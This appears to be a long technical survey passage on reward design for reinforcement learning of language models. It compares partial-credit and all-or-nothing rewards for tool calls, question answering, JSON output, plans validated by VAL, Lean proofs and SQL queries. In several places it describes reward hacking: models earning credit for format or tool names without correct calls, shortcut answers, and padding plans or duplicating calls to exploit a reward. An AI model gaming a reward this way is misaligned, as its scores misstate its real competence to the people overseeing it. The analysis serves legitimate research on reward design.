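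$$R = 6 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} - 3$$

which runs from −3 to 3. The Lyon call earns two points out of three, so its reward is $6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 3 = 1$. If every rollout in a group gets the city wrong but some also get the tool wrong, this reward separates them, while the all-or-nothing reward gives a zero-variance group.

The range of −3 to 3 matters only because there is also a separate reward of 0 or 1 for following the response format. If correctness were the only reward, the range would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When Qian and colleagues shrank the range for correctness to between −1 and 1, which made format relatively more important, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on their main benchmark fell from 46.2% to 39.5%. The scores of two 3-billion-parameter models fell by 1 to 2 points.

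### Two studies that disagree

Qian and colleagues compared four versions of the correctness reward, from fine-grained to coarse. They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls.

| What earns credit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap of names, and each value | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Exact sets of names, and each value | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
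| Tool names, and each call's arguments as a whole | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Only the complete set of calls | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

The finest reward did best on all three models, although on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the whole range is less than two points.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found the opposite on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their all-or-nothing reward gives 1 if the format, tool name and arguments are all correct, and 0 otherwise. The model trained with it scored 80.38% on BFCL's live tests, which use realistic requests, and 89.25% on the synthetic ones. Adding a partial reward of 0.2 for the correct format lowered these scores to 79.64% and 87.83%. Adding a further 0.2 for the correct tool name gave 76.61% and 88.54%.

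| | Qian and colleagues | Zhang, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Training data | 4,000 examples | Roughly 70,000 examples |
| What could earn partial credit | Format, tool names, parameter names, values | Format and tool name |
| What the headline score covers | Single calls, longer dialogues, and declining to call a tool | Single-turn calls only |
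| Better reward | Field by field | All-or-nothing |

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because neither tested the other's design. Zhang, Dong and colleagues never gave partial credit for arguments, which are usually the hard part of a call. A model that already picks the right tool most of the time learns little from credit for picking it. Qian and colleagues kept the separate format reward in every version, so even their coarsest reward gave some credit to a wrong call. That makes it more like the other study's format-credit version than its all-or-nothing version, which performed better.

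Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute their result to reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn credit for format and names without getting the call right. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly. Credit for tool names also slightly raised the synthetic score while lowering the live one, which would be odd if the model had simply learned to neglect arguments.

The benchmarks explain part of the difference too. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the finest and coarsest rewards of Qian and colleagues gave almost the same accuracy on synthetic calls, at 78.0% and 76.4%. The results differed much more on declining to call a tool when none is relevant, at 56.4% and 12.2%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues didn't test this skill. But on the Llama model, accuracy on the calls themselves also differed widely, at 74.4% and 52.0%, so the choice of benchmark can't be the whole explanation.

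Another possible explanation is the size of the model. A weaker model writes fewer fully correct calls, so an all-or-nothing reward gives it more zero-variance groups. A 7-billion-parameter model may succeed often enough not to need partial credit. *MATCH* allows a fairly direct test of this idea because it uses the 7-billion-parameter model from one study and the 4,000 training examples from the other.

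### Credit for arguments only when the tool is right

Liu and colleagues start from a flaw in adding up points for each field, which is that a call to the wrong tool can still score well. If the model calls `get_time` with `city` set to "Paris" when it should have called a different tool, the arguments are useless but still match the reference. The reward in *ToolRL* gives this call two points out of three, the same as a call to the right tool with the wrong city. The flaw gets worse as calls get longer. With ten parameters, a call to the wrong tool with all the right arguments gets 11 of 12 points, for a reward of 2.5 out of 3.

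Their solution makes each level of credit depend on the one before. A call with the wrong tool name gets nothing. The right tool name earns 0.4, the complete set of parameter names adds 0.3, and the values can add the last 0.3 only if the tool and parameter names are both right. The table compares the rewards on four calls, assuming the format is right and leaving out the separate format terms in *ToolRL* and *MATCH*. The reference call is `get_weather` with `city` set to "Paris".

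| Model's call | All-or-nothing | Format and name credit | *ToolRL* (−3 to 3) | *MATCH* (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather`, `city` = "Paris" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| `get_weather`, `city` = "Lyon" | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| `get_weather`, `town` = "Paris" | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 |
| `get_time`, `city` = "Paris" | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with three of these rewards. They tested each reward with and without a prompt-selection method that favours prompts of about average difficulty for the current model and adds some harder ones. API-Bank is a second benchmark of tool calls.

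| Reward | API-Bank, all prompts | API-Bank, selected prompts | BFCL, all prompts | BFCL, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Field by field (*ToolRL*) | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated (*MATCH*) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

Field-by-field credit beat all-or-nothing credit by almost 4 points on both benchmarks when training used all the prompts, so model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are the amount of data and the choice of what earns credit. A set of 70,000 examples may include enough prompts with mixed results for an all-or-nothing reward to work well, and credit for format and names alone may add little. No experiment has varied these two factors separately.

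The gated reward did better still, even though it is coarser on values. It treats all the values in a call as one unit, so a call with nine right values out of ten scores 0.7, the same as a call with none right. The reward in *ToolRL* gives these two calls 2.5 and −2. The gated reward is stricter about the tool, though, so its better result suggests that it matters more whether partial credit follows how a call works than how many levels it has.

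The exact weights matter less than giving credit for more than the tool name. Seven ways of dividing the credit between tool names, parameter names and values scored between 69.3% and 72.5% on API-Bank, while crediting only the tool name scored 64.2%. On smaller Qwen models, the full method was only about 1 point ahead of the published *ToolRL* scores, compared with 7.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model.

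A model could also exploit the gated reward, which divides by the number of reference calls and doesn't penalise extra predictions. A model that is unsure about the city could call `get_weather` for both Paris and Lyon and still get full marks. The field-by-field reward has the same weakness for repeated calls to one tool, because it compares tool names as sets. Requiring an exact match on the whole list of calls would prevent both problems.

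A matching reward requires reference calls, and SFT can use the same ones, which raises the question of whether tool calls need reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues found that SFT on the 4,000 examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's BFCL score from 42.0% to 36.5%, while GRPO raised it to 58.4%. In the Tool-N1 study, which used 5,518 examples, the two methods scored almost the same, with SFT on worked reasoning reaching 82.7% and GRPO reaching 83.2%.

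Chauhan and colleagues found SFT about as good as reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, at getting tool-call arguments into the right language. They tried three rewards. The coarsest gave 2 for a fully correct call, 0 if only the language was wrong, and −1 otherwise. The second gave more credit the further a call got through a series of checks, and the third averaged the language scores of the individual arguments. GRPO's benefits were small, and clearest on unfamiliar tools and in preserving the model's general reasoning. The task is narrow, with only 832 dialogue turns for training and testing, and imitation may be enough to teach a simple habit such as answering in the user's language.

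### Reference records written by a solver

For some tasks, a solver can generate the reference answers before training starts. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) does this for reasoning about rules. Each problem is a small world with facts, rules, priorities between the rules, and a question about whether an action is allowed.

In one example, Alice, an apprentice on an emergency rescue, wants to enter an archive. One rule forbids apprentices from entering, another permits entry during an emergency rescue, and a priority makes the second rule override the first. The solver works out which rules apply and which of them conflict, uses the priorities to settle the conflict, and concludes that Alice may enter. Removing the priority would leave the conflict unresolved, removing the emergency would make entry forbidden, and adding an irrelevant fact would not change the conclusion.

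The model receives two versions of a world and writes a record of how they differ. The record has five fields. The first gives the kind of edit: a reordering, an irrelevant addition, a change to a supporting fact, or a change to a priority. The other fields list the changes to the answer, to the rules and facts that support it, to the status of each argument, and to which arguments attack which. The solver solves both worlds and takes the difference between the results as the reference record.

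During training, the program only compares the model's record with the stored reference, so the reward is a matching reward even though a solver produced the reference. This method only works for problems that a program can generate and solve. Zhang built 270 families of worlds with four edited versions each, and used 480 of the resulting 1,080 pairs for training.

The stored records let Zhang compare three rewards that differ only in which parts of the match earn credit.

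- The answer-only reward checks the field for changes to the answer and ignores the others.
- The sparse reward requires the whole record to match.
- The graded reward gives credit for each field and for recognising whether the edit changed anything of substance. It subtracts credit if the model confuses an edit that matters with one that doesn't.

The first two also include small terms for layout, and all three include a term for length.

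The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model, which had already learned the format through SFT. Each reward had three training runs of 40 steps.

| Result on 240 test pairs | Sparse | Answer only | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance groups in training | 44% | 32% | 11% |
| Names the kind of edit | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Recognises whether the edit matters | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
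| Changes to the answer | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Changes to the support | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| Changes to argument status | 57.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| All four change fields right | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

No reward was best on every measure. The sparse reward was slightly best for naming the kind of edit, and the graded one was best on the individual changes. With the answer-only reward, the model learned a shortcut and reported much more often that something had changed. This helped when the answer had changed, but made the model worse at recognising edits that don't matter.

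With the graded reward, the share of zero-variance groups was a quarter of what it was with the sparse reward, but the model got all four change fields right only 1.2 points more often. As with partial credit for passing tests, the model did not improve in proportion to the increase in groups with mixed scores. The difference might grow with longer training, since 40 steps is short.

A second comparison used a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 60 steps on the sparse reward. Three versions of it then trained for 60 more steps, each with a different reward. The graded reward raised accuracy at naming the kind of edit to 33.8%, compared with 24.2% for the sparse reward and 22.1% for the answer-only reward. Guessing would give 25%, because the four kinds were equally common in the test. The model trained with the graded reward labeled 81 of 240 pairs correctly, of which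 48 were changed priorities and 33 were changed facts. It mislabeled all 120 pairs in which nothing of substance had changed.

The gain also did not transfer. On types of world absent from training, the smaller model identified the kind of edit 25.8% of the time with either the sparse or the graded reward. The graded reward still reduced confusion between edits that matter and edits that don't, from 66.7% to 57.1%. Zhang reports this test only for the smaller model, which had barely learned the task, so the larger model might transfer better.

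The study also shows that a model may learn little from matching the final answer. In a separate SFT experiment, a model trained only on the answers got every test question right, but scored zero when the task was to reject a wrong answer and give the reason.

### Exact match or word overlap

Short answers to factual questions are harder to put into a standard form than tool calls. The usual normalisation removes capitals, punctuation and articles, but "President Barack Obama" still doesn't match "Barack Obama". Many researchers therefore use word overlap (F1) instead. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

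$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the Obama answer, $P = 2/3$ and $R = 1$, so $F_1 = 0.8$, while exact match gives 0. But word overlap can also give credit to a wrong answer. If the reference is "guilty", the answer "not guilty" gets 0.67.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards on a model with 0.8 billion parameters that searches Wikipedia before it answers. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. They trained the model three times with each reward, using groups of five and at most 180 steps. The average exact-match score across seven benchmarks was 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with F1 and 30.7% with F1 plus the minimum, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model.

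The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even though the test was also scored by exact match. If the rewards were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 27. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Jayadas and colleagues used the same test questions to pick the best checkpoint of each run. One exact-match run also recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% by the end of training, so part of the difference may be that models learn more slowly with exact match.

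Their explanation is that exact matches are rare for such a small model, so most groups have zero variance, but they didn't record how often this happened. The results they did record suggest a more specific problem with unfinished attempts. On questions that need several searches, the exact-match model failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match model was right most often, at 38.6%. Exact match scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, which gives the model little incentive to finish when it is unlikely to be right, whereas F1 gives some reward for almost any sensible answer.

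Results for larger models conflict. Jayadas and colleagues cite one earlier comparison at 7 billion parameters in which F1 did better, and another at 3 billion and above in which exact match did better. In the second, the models trained on F1 stopped giving answers until the researchers added a penalty for not answering. Nobody has explained why this happened there and not in the smaller model.

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* reports the most extreme failure of exact match, in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about past conversations. With exact match and groups of four, the reward for answering stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the model could earn only a format reward of at most 0.2. After the switch to F1, the average reward for answering was 0.23 at step 5.

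The form of the answers seems to be a large part of the problem, so the questions may not have been too hard. One question asks which music streaming service the user has been using, and the reference answer is "Spotify". Even after training with F1, one model answered in a 14-word sentence that correctly named Spotify. A language model acting as judge gave this answer 5 out of 5. Exact match would give it 0, and F1 gives it only $2/15 \approx 0.13$, because 13 of the 14 words are not in the reference. A stricter instruction to answer in a few words might have made exact match workable without any drawback.

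F1 also didn't lead to much improvement. The best training mix raised the average F1 score from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. Some of what the model learned from F1 may just have been to write shorter answers.

### Form and content in JSON

For a longer JSON document, such as a recipe with ingredients, steps and nutritional information, a reward usually combines checks of form with a comparison of content. *RL-Struct* adds up five parts:

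| Part | What it checks | Most it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The text parses as JSON | 1.0 |
| Structure | Every required field name appears | 1.0 |
| Correctness | F1 between the content and the reference | 0.5 |
| Format | The output is in a marked code block | 0.4 |
| Length | The length is within limits | 0 (−0.01 if not) |

Only the correctness part of the reward needs a reference answer. A recipe in perfect form with completely wrong content would score 2.4 out of 2.9. GRPO can still learn content, because once all the rollouts in a group have perfect form, their rewards differ only because of content, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up those differences. This fits the training curves, in which validity rose quickly in the first 100 steps and correctness rose more slowly afterwards.

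Removing one part of the reward at a time shows that the model learns mainly what the reward checks. With all five parts, 92.1% of outputs were valid JSON and 89.7% had the right structure. Without the validity part, only 68.3% were valid. Without the structure part, 90.5% were still valid, but only 45.6% had the right structure. Content accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%. No run left out the correctness part, so it is unclear how much the comparison with a reference contributed.

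These results need some caution. Without the validity part of the reward, 85.2% of outputs counted as having the right structure although only 68.3% were valid JSON, so the measure of structure must accept some text that software can't parse. *RL-Struct* gives the untrained model's structural accuracy on school maths problems as 25.5% in its text and 15.2% in its table. It also lists the lack of a PPO baseline as a limitation, although its results include one of that kind.

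Constrained decoding made 100% of the same base model's outputs valid without reinforcement learning. It was about six times slower in this test, and content accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 84.5% after training with the five-part reward. If that speed is acceptable, a developer could use constrained decoding to enforce the format and base the reward entirely on content, although *RL-Struct* doesn't test this combination.

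## Testing a puzzle solution, a plan or a proof directly

A program can test some outputs without a stored answer. For a filled-in Sudoku grid, it checks that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the grid keeps the puzzle's clues. This takes a fraction of a second, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Without the check on the clues, a model could always earn the reward by printing the same valid grid for every puzzle.

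A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so comparing the grid with a stored solution would give the same result as testing it directly. Plans and proofs usually have many correct versions, and a direct test accepts all of them, including ones missing from the stored references.

### A hint about the order of solving

The natural reward for a puzzle is sparse, since the model has either solved it or not. In *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, Gupta and Gupta (2025) tested whether adding a graded reward helps on Zebra puzzles, where clues such as "the person in the red house drinks tea" determine every entry in a grid. They trained a very small model from scratch to write nine entries per puzzle, each as a row, a column and a value. After SFT on solutions with the entries in random order, it solved 27.9% of the test puzzles.

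They then used GRPO with a reward for solving the whole puzzle and another for filling in the cells in a sensible order. The order comes from a solver that fills in a cell only when the clues and the cells so far leave one possible value. If the model fills in a cell $d$ places earlier or later than the solver did, that cell scores

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

and the order reward is the average over the cells, whether or not their values are right. Before mixing the two rewards, Gupta and Gupta scaled them so that each one's share of the average reward at the start of training matched its weight.

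| Weight on solving | Weight on order | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 36.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 35.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 35.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 35.5% |

All four mixtures beat the plain reward, and a weight of 1% worked about as well as a weight of 25%. This is probably because the reward is divided by its standard deviation. In a group where no rollout solves the puzzle, only the order reward varies, so the division cancels its weight. The study gives one result per mixture, so the differences between the mixtures may be noise.

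The hint needs a reference because scoring the order requires the solver's record for every puzzle. A program could check the finished grid against the clues alone.

### Simulating a plan

Suppose block A stands on block C, block B stands on block D, and the goal is to have A and B on the table. The reference plan moves A and then B. A plan that moves B and then A works just as well, but it doesn't match the reference. Even a step-by-step comparison gives it no credit, because both steps differ.

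Ignoring the order isn't a safe fix. If A is on B instead, the model has to move A first, but a comparison that ignores order would also accept a plan that moves B first.

A validator avoids both errors by simulating the plan. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), specifying the objects, the starting state, the goal and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

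The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). Beginning with the starting state, it takes each action in turn, checks the preconditions against the current state, then applies the effects to get the next state. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is met. With A on B and B on C, the two plans go as follows.

| Plan | Move 1 | Move 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
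| A, then B | Nothing is on A, so A can move. B is now clear. | Nothing is on B, so B can move. | Valid: both are on the table |
| B, then A | A is on B, so the precondition fails. | Not reached | Invalid |

Finding a plan can be much harder than simulating one. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, gave the planner OPTIC 48 block-stacking problems, many of them deliberately complex, and it solved only 22 within the limit of five minutes each. The language model GPT-5.2 solved all 48, in an average of 102 seconds. (A model can also write the PDDL problem itself and leave the search to a planner, which calls for a solver reward.)

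VAL itself could contain bugs, and some parts of PDDL are ambiguous. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) wrote a validator for a fragment of PDDL and proved that it follows their formal definition of the language. Its speed was competitive with VAL's, so a verified checker doesn't have to be slow.

### Turning VAL's verdicts into a reward

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Their reward has four values:

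| VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid and reaches the goal | +1 |
| The plan runs but doesn't reach the goal | +0.1 |
| An action's precondition fails | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

Oddly, a plan that VAL can't read scores higher than one with a failed precondition. In the study's groups of three, an unreadable plan grouped with two that have failed preconditions gets an advantage of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the same as a valid plan gets when the other two fail equally. A plan that stops after one legal move also scores higher than one with nineteen correct moves and an error in the twentieth.

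These flaws may have done little harm here, because the model had already learned the syntax through SFT. Belcamino and colleagues found that rewards were extremely sparse without SFT. They first trained the model on one pass through a set of plans from a classical planner in ten domains, after which it wrote valid plans for 51.9% of the test problems. For both SFT and reinforcement learning, they used a compact notation without step numbers or brackets, which a program converted back for VAL.

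| Training | All ten domains | Blocksworld | Other nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, three epochs, standard notation | 82.9% | 90% | 82.1% |
| SFT, three epochs, compact notation | 72.2% | 4% | 79.8% |
| SFT, then VAL reward, compact notation | 78.1% | 92% | 76.6% |

In the compact notation, reinforcement learning beat three epochs of SFT by 6 points, but the whole lead came from Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, where SFT scored 4%. Reinforcement learning was about 3 points behind on the other nine domains. In the standard notation, SFT scored 96%, 50% and 90% on Blocksworld after successive epochs, so the 4% may just be an unlucky checkpoint. Each result comes from a single run.

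None of the gains carried over to new domains, and every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems from two domains absent from training. The plans mostly used correct syntax and rarely broke a precondition, but they went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal. Models trained only with SFT did the same, so the +0.1 that the reward gives such plans doesn't alone explain the wandering.

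### Credit for progress through a plan

Fan and colleagues use a more finely graded reward for planning problems with safety rules. One rule requires block 1 to be on the table at some point before block 2 is. They sort each plan into one of five classes based on VAL's messages, and in three of the classes the reward also depends on progress.

| Result | Reward | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
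| Success | 1 | None |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 | Share of the goal conditions met |
| Failed precondition | −0.6 to −0.3 | Steps before the error |
| Broken safety rule | −0.9 to −0.6 | Steps before the error |
| Unreadable plan | −1 | None |

For the two kinds of error, progress is the step at which the first error occurs, $t$, divided by the length of a reference plan, $L$. If $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the range, the reward is

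$$r = r_{\text{low}} + (r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) \times \frac{t}{L}$$

A plan with a failed precondition at step 5, where the reference plan has 10 steps, scores $-0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.45$.

Fan and colleagues divide by the reference length because a model could otherwise improve its ratio by writing a shorter plan. The reward therefore needs a reference plan, but only for its length. A model can still gain credit without making progress by picking up a block and putting it down again a few times, which delays its first error.

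They intend a milder failure always to score higher than a more serious one, but two of their ranges overlap. A plan with a precondition that fails at step 9 of 10 gets −0.33, while a legal plan that meets none of the goal conditions gets −0.4. This may be reasonable, as the first plan could be one mistake away from success.

After SFT, a 14-billion-parameter model solved an average of 87% of the test problems across four domains, and GRPO raised this to 95.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 72% to 85.5%. GRPO also reduced the share of plans that broke safety rules. In a domain about ferrying cars, for example, it fell from 16% to 4% for the smaller model. The study didn't compare this reward with a plain success reward, so it is unclear how much the credit for progress contributed.

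Fan and colleagues trained both models on all four test domains, so only the test problems were new. They describe their results as generalising across domains, but the results don't conflict with the 0% that Belcamino and colleagues found in unseen domains.

### What Lean's kernel checks

In formal mathematics, the model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. A Lean proof usually consists of *tactics*, which are commands that simplify the goal or split it into parts. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, give an example in which $y(x) = -3x + 5$ and the task is to prove that $y(x) - 3 = -3x + 2$ for every $x$. The proof has three tactics:

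1. `intro x` takes an arbitrary number $x$.
2. `rw [h]` replaces $y(x)$ with $-3x + 5$, which is the hypothesis `h`.
3. `ring` does the remaining algebra.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, explain how Lean processes a proof like this. Lean first elaborates each tactic, working out how it applies to the current goal, what remains to be proved, and whether there are any errors. This produces a fully detailed proof in Lean's underlying logic, where every statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, then checks that the object has the type of the original theorem. Because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, a bug in a tactic such as `ring` can't by itself make Lean accept a false theorem.

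The kernel accepts any valid proof of the formal statement, so training needs only the statement, not an example proof. The kernel does not check whether the statement faithfully translates the original problem.

Training also needs a time limit for checking each proof, so a correct proof that takes Lean too long to check counts as a failure. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results and the 15-second limit gave the best overall. Kim and Yun suggest that a moderately short limit helps by favouring concise proofs.

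### Finer rewards for proofs

Ji and colleagues tested whether a success-or-failure reward is enough for proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the DAPO variant of GRPO and measured pass@32 on miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 competition-style problems. The finer rewards each added one term:

| Reward | miniF2F, pass@32 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
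| Plus the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Plus the average power of the tactics | 68.0% |
| Plus how far each tactic reduces the number of open goals | 67.2% |

The three finer rewards performed almost the same as the plain reward. One led to two more solved problems, another to one fewer and the third to three fewer.

These terms also apply only to successful proofs. A failed proof gets the same score however close it came, so the experiment doesn't test partial credit for failed attempts. Ji and colleagues say fewer tactics often indicate a more elegant proof, but their formula adds a point for each tactic, which favours longer proofs.

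Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from using Lean's error messages as text. When a proof fails, the model reads the message and writes a corrected version. Its first attempts scored 64.7%, and one round of corrections raised this to 68.4%. Reinforcement learning without the error messages reached 65.5%.

Kim and Yun give different credit to different parts of a failed proof. In a successful proof, every tactic gets a score of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, while the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1, because the later ones build on a broken step. The tactics before the error still get a negative score because a step can be logically valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

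The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. It does this only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic. If one proof in a group of four succeeds, the success rate is 0.25 and the numbers are:

| Tactic | Ordinary advantage | Tactic term | Total at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
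| Before the error in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

The update therefore discourages sound steps in a failed proof almost as much as unsound ones. The tactic term matters more when every proof in the group fails. The ordinary advantage is then zero, but the tactic terms are −0.05 and −0.1, so the model still learns something from the group.

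Kim and Yun tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter provers. The table gives pass@64 on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
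| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combination was never worse than the whole-proof reward, but at most 1.3 points better. Some of this gain may have little to do with finding the error. In another test, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, regardless of where the error was. STP-Lean still scored 58.7% on miniF2F, half a point below the full method, although it lost 0.9 points on ProofNet. Much of the benefit on miniF2F may come from giving extra weight to the tokens that name the tactics.

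### Rare proofs that GRPO neglects

Since Lean can check proofs automatically, a user can generate hundreds of attempts at a theorem and keep any that passes. Pass@k for a large k is then the measure that matters. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that GRPO can lower it. They trained a prover on 9,600 theorems with 32 rollouts each. GRPO greatly improved the results for up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts the model solved fewer theorems than it had before GRPO.

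To improve pass@512, training has to help with theorems that the model proves about once in 512 attempts. The chance that at least one of 512 attempts at such a theorem succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{512}\right)^{512} \approx 63\%$$

If the model rarely proves a theorem, training that makes correct proofs 20% more likely can raise pass@512 to about 70%. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, the same change raises pass@1 from 50% to 60% but barely affects pass@512, which was already practically 100%.

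He and colleagues then examined which correct proofs GRPO had reinforced. For each of the first 800 theorems, they ranked the 32 rollouts by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually favoured the correct proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. They call this *rank bias*. GRPO's objective doesn't itself favour likely proofs. They suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's parameters, but haven't confirmed this.

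Their remedy is to give rare correct proofs a higher reward. If the most likely proof in the group has rank 1, a correct proof scores

$$r_i = 1 - 0.25 \times \frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}$$

and a wrong proof still scores 0. Suppose that in a group of four, only the third most likely proof is wrong. The correct proofs score 0.81, 0.88 and 1, from most to least likely. Their advantages are 0.36, 0.52 and 0.83, whereas a 0/1 reward would give each of them 0.58.

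The training program still skips groups in which every proof is right or every proof is wrong. An update can discourage a correct proof, although He and colleagues say that skipping these groups means correctness still determines whether the update encourages or discourages a proof. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the most likely correct proof scores only 0.76, below the mean reward of about 0.85, so the update makes that proof less likely. This may contribute to the small loss they report in pass@1 and pass@2.

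Repeating the update on the same rollouts also reduces the problem. Once the likely proofs reach GRPO's clipping limit, further updates mainly affect the rarer ones. But each additional pass adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved with 32 attempts. Training went through the theorems only once, so each was new to the model when it made its attempts.

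| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. In a separate run, this penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but barely improved on the untrained model, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gains.

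He and colleagues then trained a model with both changes on 11,000 theorems and compared it with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which started from the same model and used ordinary GRPO. With 128 attempts, their model proved 88.8% of 200 held-out theorems similar to its training data, while DeepSeek's proved 87.5%. On miniF2F, their model scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's 51.2%. These differences are close to the variation between repeated tests, and the two models trained on different theorems.

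## Running a database query and comparing the rows

In text-to-SQL, the model receives a question and a database's schema (a description of its tables and columns), and writes a query in the database language SQL to find the answer. Correct queries can look very different, so most researchers run the model's query and a stored reference query and compare the rows they return. This comparison is called *execution match*.

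### Three queries on five rows

Suppose a shop has this table, `orders`, and a user asks which cities have had an order of more than 100.

| id | customer | city | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Paris | 120 |
| 2 | Ben | Rome | 80 |
| 3 | Chloe | Paris | 150 |
| 4 | Dev | Oslo | 60 |
| 5 | Eva | Rome | 200 |

Here are the stored reference query and two queries that a model might write:

- Reference: `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM orders WHERE amount > 100`
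- MAX query: `SELECT city FROM orders GROUP BY city HAVING MAX(amount) > 100`
- COUNT query: `SELECT city FROM orders GROUP BY city HAVING COUNT(*) > 1`

All three queries return Paris and Rome. The MAX query keeps each city whose largest order is above 100, which is correct whatever the table contains. A text comparison with the reference would reject it, which is a false negative.

The COUNT query finds cities with more than one order, which isn't what the user asked. Execution match accepts it only because Paris and Rome happen to have two orders each, so this is a false positive. If Dev's order had been for 160, the other two queries would also have returned Oslo, and the COUNT query would have failed the match.

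No program can decide for every pair of queries whether they always return the same rows, so execution match compares only the rows they return on the available data. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) states the assumption explicitly: "we assume that if the answer is correct, so is the code."

The assumption is weakest when the reference returns no rows, because any wrong query that also returns nothing then earns the full reward. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, found many such references in the training data of BIRD and Spider, the two main text-to-SQL benchmarks. They removed these and any queries that took over five seconds to run, which cut about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions.

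### Deciding whether the rows match

BIRD's own check turns each result into a set of rows and tests whether the two sets are equal, so it ignores duplicate rows and row order. If the model writes the reference query without `DISTINCT`, the result lists Paris twice, and the check still accepts it. But the check compares columns by position, so it rejects a right answer whose columns are in a different order.

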